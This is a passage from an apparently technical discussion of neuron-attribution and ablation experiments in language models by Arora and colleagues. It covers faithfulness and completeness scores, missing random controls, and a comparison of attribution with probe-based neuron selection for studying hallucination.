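$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

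Here $m(M)$ is the score of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the score with all neurons ablated, $m(C)$ the score with only the selected ones intact, and $m(\overline{C})$ the score with only the others intact. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues report that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour, and that about 200 give nearly perfect scores on both measures. (They count the same neuron at two token positions as two units.)

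The main text has no random-neuron control. That omission matters less here than it would for a one-point change in accuracy, because the scale already includes a model with all its neurons ablated. Keeping only 200 random neurons out of hundreds of thousands would probably give faithfulness near 0, and ablating 200 random neurons would probably leave completeness near 1. Random sets from the same layers with equally large contributions would still usefully test whether layer and contribution size explain part of the result.

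The selected neurons carry the difference between singular and plural in four simple sentence patterns. This doesn't show that 100 neurons produce the verb, because the ablated neurons keep their average activity, which can supply whatever all the sentences have in common, and the attention layers keep running.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. They could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions by scaling a single neuron. In an example about Dallas, suppressing a small group of neurons related to Texas made the model name the capital of a different state. A random disturbance is unlikely to cause such a specific error. But they chose the scaling factor for each group in this example from a range of −4 to 4, and they did not report results for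 random groups with scaling factors chosen in the same way.

### Selection by attribution and selection by a probe

The earlier formula for an output change shows how these methods differ from a probe. With $\varphi_j$ as the angle between a neuron's output vector and the gradient, Arora and colleagues' score is roughly

$$\Delta z_j\,(w_j\cdot g) = \Delta z_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi_j$$

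The NeuroActiSep ranking also multiplies a difference in activity by the length $\lVert w_j\rVert$, but it leaves out the direction. It can therefore rank a neuron highly even if its output has no effect on the answer, while attribution gives that neuron a score near zero. HONES includes direction by comparing each neuron's output with the direction of the correct answer.

Attribution methods choose neurons that appear to affect the output, so a large effect in a later intervention is partly expected. Testing on new examples confirms that the estimated effects are real, and random controls show how concentrated they are in the chosen neurons. But these results don't show that neurons chosen by a hallucination probe have similar effects. A high attribution score also doesn't make a neuron a good detector of hallucinations, because a neuron can support an answer equally strongly whether the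 answer is true or false.

Hallucination is also harder to study this way than grammar. Changing one word makes a singular subject plural, but no equally simple edit turns a question the model can answer into one it can't while leaving everything else the same. Arora and colleagues found that attribution also worked without paired sentences, using zero activity as the reference point. A hallucination study could therefore use the logit of the true answer minus that of the model's false answer as $m$, and rank the neurons both by attribution and with a probe. Silencing the top neurons from each ranking and, for comparison, random sets matched by layer and size of change would show whether the neurons that best predict a false answer also help to produce it.
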